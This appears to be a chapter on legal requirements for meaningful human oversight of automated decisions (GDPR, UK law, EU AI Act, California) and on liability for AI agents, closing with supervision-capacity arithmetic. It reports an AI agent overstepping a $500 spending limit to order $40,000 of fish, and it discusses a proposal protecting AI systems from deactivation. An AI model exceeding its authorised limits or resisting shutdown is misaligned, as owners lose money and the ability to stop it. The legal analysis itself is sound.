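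## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

The weapons talks have produced no binding rule on human control, but civilian law has one. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions about people that software makes alone. Newer British, European and Californian rules also describe what the human overseeing the software must know and be able to do.

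### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

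When Article 22 applies to a decision, having a person reconsider it afterwards is a safeguard. The article doesn't apply if a person takes part before the decision is made, so companies have an obvious way to avoid it by employing someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

Europe's data protection authorities stated in joint guidelines that human oversight of automated decisions must be more than "a token gesture", according to the Spanish regulator's summary in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there was and at what stage. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that, under the first draft,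 reviewers were also expected to consider any further information the affected person had supplied.

These criteria describe the reviewer's position and how she should work, but they don't specify a result to judge her by. If she approves 998 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may be very good or she may not be checking them, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

### When a score is the decision

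The person who makes the decision may also work for a different company from the one that runs the automated system. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

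In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies under three conditions: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have serious effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision.

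The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank would owe her an explanation but could not give it, since banks generally don't know how the agency calculates the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

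Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges accepted the German court's description of the banks' reliance on the score. They therefore didn't have to decide how strong the reliance must be. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers is clearly covered, while one that refuses 60 of them after reading their bank statements probably isn't. National courts will have to decide the cases in between. The remedy is also slightly awkward, because OQ's right to human intervention now applies to the agency as well, and its staff can correct a score but can't grant her a loan.

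### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a different problem in April 2023, because Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed the decisions. One of three linked cases concerned four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that Uber accused the drivers of fraud without any personal contact, and that they lost significant income.

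A lower court had accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal judges found on the facts that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer in the lower court. The decisions were therefore solely automated in law, although people had taken part in them. The reviewers were like Roff and Moyes's button-presser, and here a court attached consequences to the finding.

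The judges applied the same article to Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm. TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* reports that Ola had docked one driver's earnings without human involvement, and that the court ordered it to disclose the "fraud probability" and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that trade secrecy did not excuse the companies from explaining their decisions, and that a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber in October 2023. In a statement published by TaxiPoint, Uber maintained that people had made the decisions and that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

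In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger sanction, fining Uber €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when they suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says that it never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. It told Reuters that it would appeal (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

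The fine shows that regulators will impose heavy penalties when a required human is missing from an automated decision. The Amsterdam ruling is still the more useful precedent on how good human involvement must be.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

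British statute now refers to meaningful human involvement, but fewer decisions are unlawful without it. Under the EU rule, a solely automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain that remains broadly true only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or that rely on one particular legal basis. A firm may automate other significant decisions if it tells people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the regulator describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive.

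With Parliament's approval, ministers can also declare by regulation that a kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to declare that rubber-stamping hiring decisions does not count, or that a quick glance is enough.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would not count as entirely automated even if the officer with that opportunity never used it, so this part of the Act requires only nominal control.

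For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the human to do the following for every decision:

- review it at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
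- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind it.

The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the HR manager meets the test by reviewing the data before deciding to issue a warning. A bank does not meet the test if its software raises credit limits by itself and a person looks only at cases that customers challenge.

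The ICO also excludes designing or building the system, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. On this view, neither van Diggelen's prior control nor the agenda that Baum and colleagues want people to write for an AI agent would be enough. The draft does let people decide some things in advance. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, a machine that rejects the others is only applying a human decision. But a lettings platform that assesses applicants from their payment history and past behaviour makes its own decision. The distinction between evaluating a person and applying a rule somebody has already set will be hard to draw for software that follows a long list of written instructions with some discretion.

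Practice lags behind the guidance. After studying recruitment, the ICO concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

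### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law regulates the organisation that makes a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the company that builds the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the product or specifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

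The overseer must be in a position to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to tell employers if the ranking is unreliable for people with career breaks, and give recruiters a way to move such a candidate up the list. Under Article 26, the employer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a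 law may exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest part. The provider has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough to meet that duty, even though people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. The provider also can't control much of what causes the bias, such as an employer's quota of 200 applications a day. The deployer's duty to give overseers the "necessary support" could cover workload, but the article doesn't mention time.

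The high-risk obligations are not yet binding. In 2026, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

### Does Article 14 fit AI agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many aren't high-risk. One of their examples is a vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Selling snacks isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 presumably wouldn't have required a human overseer.

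Under the EU AI Act, an agent that reads applications, books interviews and sends rejections would be high-risk because it works in recruitment. But Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, fits such an agent poorly. It lets the overseer reverse an output, which suits a ranking that she reviews before anyone acts on it. The agent may have rejected forty candidates before she sees what it did, and the stop button can only prevent further rejections. The provider also has to identify oversight measures before the product goes on sale, but the employer may connect the agent to its email and calendar months later.

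Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. They conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act does require oversight to match a system's autonomy, which could justify requiring human approval before irreversible steps, but someone would still have to write that into a technical standard.

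In October 2026, Britain's new Information Commission called for evidence on AI agents. It had taken over the ICO's functions a week earlier, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Commission expects approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent could do with personal data, and suggests registering each agent to an owner with a set purpose and permissions. The Commission considers an agent's autonomy "not an excuse for poor compliance". This approach is more practical than reviewing every step, but it is hard to reconcile with the draft guidance, under which a significant decision has no meaningful human involvement if nobody reviews it beforehand.

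### California

California's privacy regulations set rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, firing, lending and housing. These businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations define human involvement in terms close to the British definition. It takes a decision outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice beforehand and let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

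In 2026 California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill. If an employer relied mainly on software in deciding to fire someone, that bill would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information. As with "solely" in Article 22, how much the ban protects workers depends on how much human involvement is enough for a decision to no longer count as made by AI "alone".

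### The rules compared

| Rule | Which decisions | Competence of the human | Authority to overrule | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Able to assess all the relevant data | Must be able to change the decision | Record of the degree and stage of human involvement |
| UK 2025 Act, with draft guidance | The same, but mostly allowed with safeguards | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | Discretion and authority, before the decision applies | Record of how the person was involved |
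| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2027 and 2028) | Uses of high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Competence, training and support; aware of automation bias | Can disregard, override, reverse or stop | Provider's technical documentation; deployer's logs |
| California privacy regulations (from 2027) | Significant ones in work, credit, housing, education and health care | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | The definition requires no record of the review |

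The rules are most consistent about the reviewer's authority to change the result, which an employer can grant in a job description. They are vaguer about competence and weakest on proof that the review works. A record may show that a trained person with this authority opened a file, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. The AI Act comes closest to requiring such evidence, because Article 9 obliges providers to test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, but the Act does not set a success rate for overseers.

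### Green's criticism

This missing evidence is central to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green of the University of Michigan. He surveyed 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, as experiments on human supervision suggest. Second, the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can buy questionable fraud-detection software, add a caseworker who signs each result, and assure the public that a human decides. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the caseworker.

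Green wants to make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Caseworkers can meet the British criteria and still make decisions worse. Suppose software assesses 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. Caseworkers correct 30 of those mistakes but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct results, which raises the total to 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 errors. Records of their involvement would not reveal this problem, but a trial on old claims with known answers would.

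Defenders of the existing rules can reply that a human does more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including giving reasons, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. An Uber driver who loses his account wants somebody to listen to him, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and her colleagues agree with Green that legislators often add a human without specifying the person's role or providing what the person needs to perform it. Biber, another legal scholar, argues that meaningful human participation is necessary because automated decision-making is social as well as technical.

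A second reply is that requiring meaningful human involvement can expose token review as well as provide cover for it. The Amsterdam ruling supports this. Uber pointed to its human reviewers, but the judges examined what the reviewers actually did and rejected the defence. However, the drivers had to find out that software was involved, sue, lose and appeal, and the ruling came up to five years after the deactivations. Testing the human review beforehand would protect people who never sue.

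Prior testing would also cost more, and a test result goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or the caseload changes. Green wrote about governments, so private employers would need a regulator to take the place of the public vote. His main point still holds, but these are reasons to limit prior testing to serious decisions and to repeat it.

His criticism applies most strongly to Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts. Under these laws, once a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant loses the specific rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, even if the reviewer misses most errors. The criticism applies less to Article 14, which requires human oversight in addition to separate duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management. A provider can't escape those duties by adding an overseer.

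## Tool or agent in courts and legislation

The rules on automated decisions try to involve a person before harm occurs. After harm occurs, a court may have to decide who is responsible, and the parties often argue about whether the software was only a tool or acted by itself. Either description can help either side. If a chatbot is only part of a company's website, the company is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. But a firm that sells hiring software can blame the employers who use it by calling it only a tool. To disown a mistake, a company may claim that software acted by itself, while a rejected job applicant may make the same claim to show that the software's maker helped to reject him.

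### Responsibility stays with people

In 2010 two British research councils invited a group of experts to write principles for robotics. The group described robots as tools and products, and wrote that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Its last principle was that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, much as they can trace a car's keeper from its number plate.

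The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who took part, defended the same view in an essay that year, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a title she later regretted. She meant that robots should be servants that people own. In her view, people decide whether to build a robot and what goals it will pursue, so its behaviour results from their decisions. Calling the robot a responsible agent shifts blame away from the people who could have decided differently.

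Bryson's rule is about how people should build and treat machines, so showing that a robot is unpredictable doesn't refute it. Bryson can reply that nobody should sell a robot they can't answer for. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't identify which person is responsible. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, calls computer programs instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The Restatement and product law both treat the program as a tool, but the Restatement points to the user as the responsible person and product law points to the manufacturer.

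### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Its members were worried about the responsibility gap, and they listed this option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind, since companies have it and can own property and be sued.

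Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied that people would hide behind electronic persons. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, call this danger "responsibility laundering". For example, a delivery firm could register each of its robots as an electronic person with almost no money. A pedestrian injured by a robot could then win her case against it and collect almost nothing. Companies already limit their owners' losses in this way, but courts can fine or imprison a company's human directors.

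A legislature can protect the pedestrian by requiring the robot's owner to carry insurance, as it does for cars. Supporters could answer that every electronic person would need insurance too, but that would give her no more protection, and the firm would have less reason to be careful. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

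Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Ning and Ding call these laws reactive and regret that they leave no intermediate status. The bans prevent the delivery firm's manoeuvre, but they don't establish who pays instead. They also don't prevent someone from setting up an ordinary company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, a possibility the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described.

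### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after their grandmother's death. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later explained that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

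Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reprints the tribunal's answer.

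The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's interpretation of an argument the airline didn't explain. The argument fails even if the chatbot was more like an employee than a web page, because companies are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is.

Moffatt could win only if the tribunal found Air Canada at fault, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. That requires a careless, untrue statement that the customer reasonably relied on and lost money as a result. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that visitors needn't check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $812.02 in total.

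The decision doesn't bind other courts, and nobody seems to have given evidence about how the chatbot worked. A harder case would be one where a company tested its chatbot thoroughly and it still gave a customer a wrong answer. The chatbot would still be part of the website, but the company might not have been negligent. Calling software a tool identifies who is responsible for it, but whether they have to pay depends on the standard of fault.

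### Workday and the word "agent"

Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, wants to be treated as separate from those employers, much as Air Canada wanted to be treated as separate from its chatbot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its platform, and every employer had turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

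The federal laws against discrimination in hiring bind employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the laws didn't cover it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin reasoned in four steps:

1. An employer can't escape these laws by handing over its traditional functions, such as hiring, to someone else. Courts elsewhere had already held outside firms liable as agents when they took on such functions.
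2. Courts look at which function the employer delegated, not at how the agent performs it. It therefore makes no difference whether a person in an office or a program rejects the applicants.
3. According to Mobley, Workday's software doesn't just apply the employers' criteria by rote. It recommends some candidates and rejects others, which is a traditional part of hiring.
4. Workday may therefore be the employers' agent, and an agent counts as an employer.

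Lin contrasted this with ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of the email provider that delivers the rejections.

She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable in this case unless the vendor was.

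The agent in this ruling is the company, not its software. Lin used the software's part in the decision to find that the company may also have to answer for it, whereas Air Canada used much the same idea to argue that it wasn't responsible. Her test is also less demanding than the philosophical and causal definitions of agency, because the program only needs to play a part in a decision that employers used to make themselves. It doesn't need goals or any ability to adapt.

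The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. According to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*, the commission argued that a vendor may be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, holding that producing a score counts as the decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

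Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, since he had found the jobs himself. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs in other states. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* attributes this ruling to the applicants' allegation that Workday designs, trains and runs the screening tools from California, so the scores and rejections originate there. If that view prevails, a vendor's home state could regulate its software's effects across the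 country.

In September the applicants asked for class status, arguing that individual suits would be unrealistically complex and expensive (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The company argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools differently, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the tools ever scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

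Workday also points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little by itself, because most applications for any job end that way. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the tools, but according to Workday, the data the applicants obtained doesn't include ages.

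Workday's defence depends on human oversight. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Workday has a good argument that it is selling a tool if recruiters read the applications and use the score as one consideration among several. But if they never open the applications that score badly, the customers' control is nominal and the software makes the decision. How recruiters use the score may differ between employers, which helps Workday resist a group lawsuit. Without one, thousands of people would each have to find out what happened to their application, and few could afford to.

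### Who pays for a ruinous order?

Several new rules deal with AI systems that act without a person's approval, and an example can show how they apply. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that the vending machine agent that lost money at the Wall Street Journal also ordered live fish. Suppose a shopkeeper tells the AI agent that restocks her shelves to keep each order under $500. One night it orders $40,000 worth of tropical fish. The wholesaler ships them and sends an invoice that would bankrupt her.

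The wholesaler's claim is a matter of contract. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting that states can copy into their own legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under this rule, the order is the shopkeeper's, and she can't defend herself by saying that the agent placed it.

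The model law also covers unexpected orders. The wholesaler can't rely on the order if the shopkeeper couldn't reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. For example, if a corner shop's first order is for $40,000 worth of fish, the wholesaler ought to suspect that the shopkeeper didn't expect it.

However, if the wholesaler uses software too, no salesman is there to become suspicious. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a trading platform, programs had exchanged one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades. Most of the judges held that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who had programmed the winning side, since programs have none. He hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the platform had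 been wrong to cancel. By that reasoning, the shopkeeper would probably owe the money. The phrase "should have known" in the model law gives her a better chance, because a court could ask why the wholesaler's system had no check for strange orders.

She might then sue the company that built the agent. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower rule in Connecticut, where since October 2026 employers can't use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

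AB 316 bars developers from pleading that the agent acted by itself, but defendants can still offer evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A developer can therefore plead that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the fish purchase, which is Matthias's argument in another form. A court could answer that the developer needed only to foresee that an agent with access to a bank account might overspend. The statute leaves that question to judges and juries, and it doesn't cancel any limits on liability in the developer's terms of service.

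The European Union goes further for some kinds of harm. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the court may presume one.

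The directive therefore makes manufacturers responsible for the unpredictable learning that worried Matthias. Requiring them to pay compensation is easier to justify than blaming them, since they can raise their prices to cover the cost of accidents. Manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

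The directive doesn't help the shopkeeper, because it compensates people for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not for a business's financial losses. It would cover a customer whose home burned down because an AI system mismanaged the heating. An AI agent that sends messages and spends money will mostly cause losses that the directive doesn't cover.

### Between tool and person

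*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing AI agents and finds two main descriptions of an AI agent, as a system that pursues goals as a tool for its user and as an agent that acts for a principal. The second description suggests borrowing the law that governs estate agents, brokers and employees.

Noam Kolt, a law professor, applies agency law to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents*. Agency law exists because a principal can't watch everything her agent does. The agent knows more than she does, has discretion, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass the work on to others. Kolt finds the same problems with AI agents, but doubts that the usual remedies will work. Bonuses don't motivate software, which acts too fast for anyone to watch and has no assets to recover in a lawsuit. He therefore uses agency law mainly to identify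 the problems, and calls for new technical and legal measures that make agents' actions visible and assign liability for them.

Agency law, if applied directly to the fish order, could change who bears the loss. An agent can bind its principal only within its authority. The shopkeeper had authorised orders only up to $500, so the wholesaler would have to show apparent authority, meaning that her own conduct gave the wholesaler reason to think the agent could spend more. If she had let similar orders through before, she would have to pay. Otherwise, the wholesaler might have to take the fish back. She has a weaker defence under the pure tool view, because her private instructions to a machine don't matter to anyone else.

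But when a human agent exceeds his authority, the other side can usually sue him, whereas an AI agent has no money to pay damages. The wholesaler would bear the loss unless a legislature made the developer or an insurer liable in the agent's place. The duty of loyalty is easier to adapt. If the developer earned a commission from the wholesaler and had trained the agent to favour that wholesaler, the shopkeeper would have a complaint that people tend to overlook when they treat the agent as a mere tool.

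Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights or personhood. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for their users without the reluctance that sometimes stops human accomplices. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break certain important laws, even when a user tells them to. The proposal would not affect the fish order as it stands, because buying fish is legal. If the fish belonged to a protected species, the agent would have a duty not to buy them, and a breach of that duty would help show that the developer had built the agent badly. People would still bear the penalties, so the proposal would set a legal standard for the agent's conduct without making the agent, which can't pay, a defendant.

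The gap is more serious in criminal law, because most crimes require intent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through online platforms to do physical tasks. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent pays a courier to carry the protected fish across a border. The courier thinks it is an ordinary delivery, the shopkeeper asked only for stock, and the agent can't legally have a guilty mind. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and would make developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. This closes the gap, but it might punish a courier who had no way of knowing what was in the box. It would be fairer to hold the people who set the agent's spending limits and permissions liable, since they could have prevented the purchase.

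Ning and Ding want a scale instead of a choice between tool and person. They would assess each system on its computing, its physical presence, its social relationships and its capacity to think and plan, and then place it in one of three categories:

- "Confined actors", such as industrial robot arms and recommendation algorithms, would come under stricter product liability.
- "Socially-aware interactors", such as AI tutors and companion robots, would bring duties of care for those who make and deploy them.
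- "Integrated agents", mostly future systems that set long-term goals, would have a limited legal personhood modelled on that of companies.

An agent that only fills in order forms would probably be a confined actor, and its manufacturer would be mainly responsible for the fish. If the same agent also chatted with customers every day, it could move into the second category, and the shopkeeper would share the duties of care. Ning and Ding would reassess systems after major updates or a long period of use, which suits software that keeps changing. But their scale gives priority to social relationships, which have little to do with how much damage an agent can do. The shopkeeper's agent is dangerous because it can spend her money, whatever its relationship with her customers.

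The second category would also give the systems some protection, including against "arbitrary deactivation". Ning and Ding justify this by pointing to people who come to depend on companion robots. A rule requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a robot could protect those people. But if the system itself had the right, a shopkeeper who wanted to switch off an agent in the middle of a buying spree might first have to show that her reasons weren't arbitrary.

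## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Most of the rules and proposals so far rely on a person to review what a machine does. Whether her review works depends on how much time she has for each case and how often she notices a mistake. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the time, and since the 1990s researchers have run experiments on how often people notice a machine's mistakes.

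### How many machines can one person supervise?

Roboticists use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many similar robots one operator can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then

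fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can run for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4, because the operator has time to attend to three other robots while the first one runs.

Measured fan-outs tend to be small. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. By the fan-out formula, even the planning robot took up about 43% of the operator's time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though its own results suggest that some tasks have no such limit.

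The formula doesn't measure whether the operator understands what she is looking at. If she cuts each interaction from 20 seconds to 5, her fan-out rises from 4 to 13, but she may no longer know what any of the robots is doing. An operator can therefore have a high fan-out and control the robots in name only.

The same limit applies to someone who reviews decisions one at a time. At 20 seconds a case, she can review 1,440 cases in eight hours without a break. If 1% of the machine's outputs are wrong, about 14 of those cases contain a mistake, or one every 33 minutes on average. If she catches half, she misses about 7. A system that made 144,000 decisions a day would need 100 reviewers working at this pace. Few people could assess a benefit claim or a job application properly in 20 seconds, so it would need more reviewers in practice.

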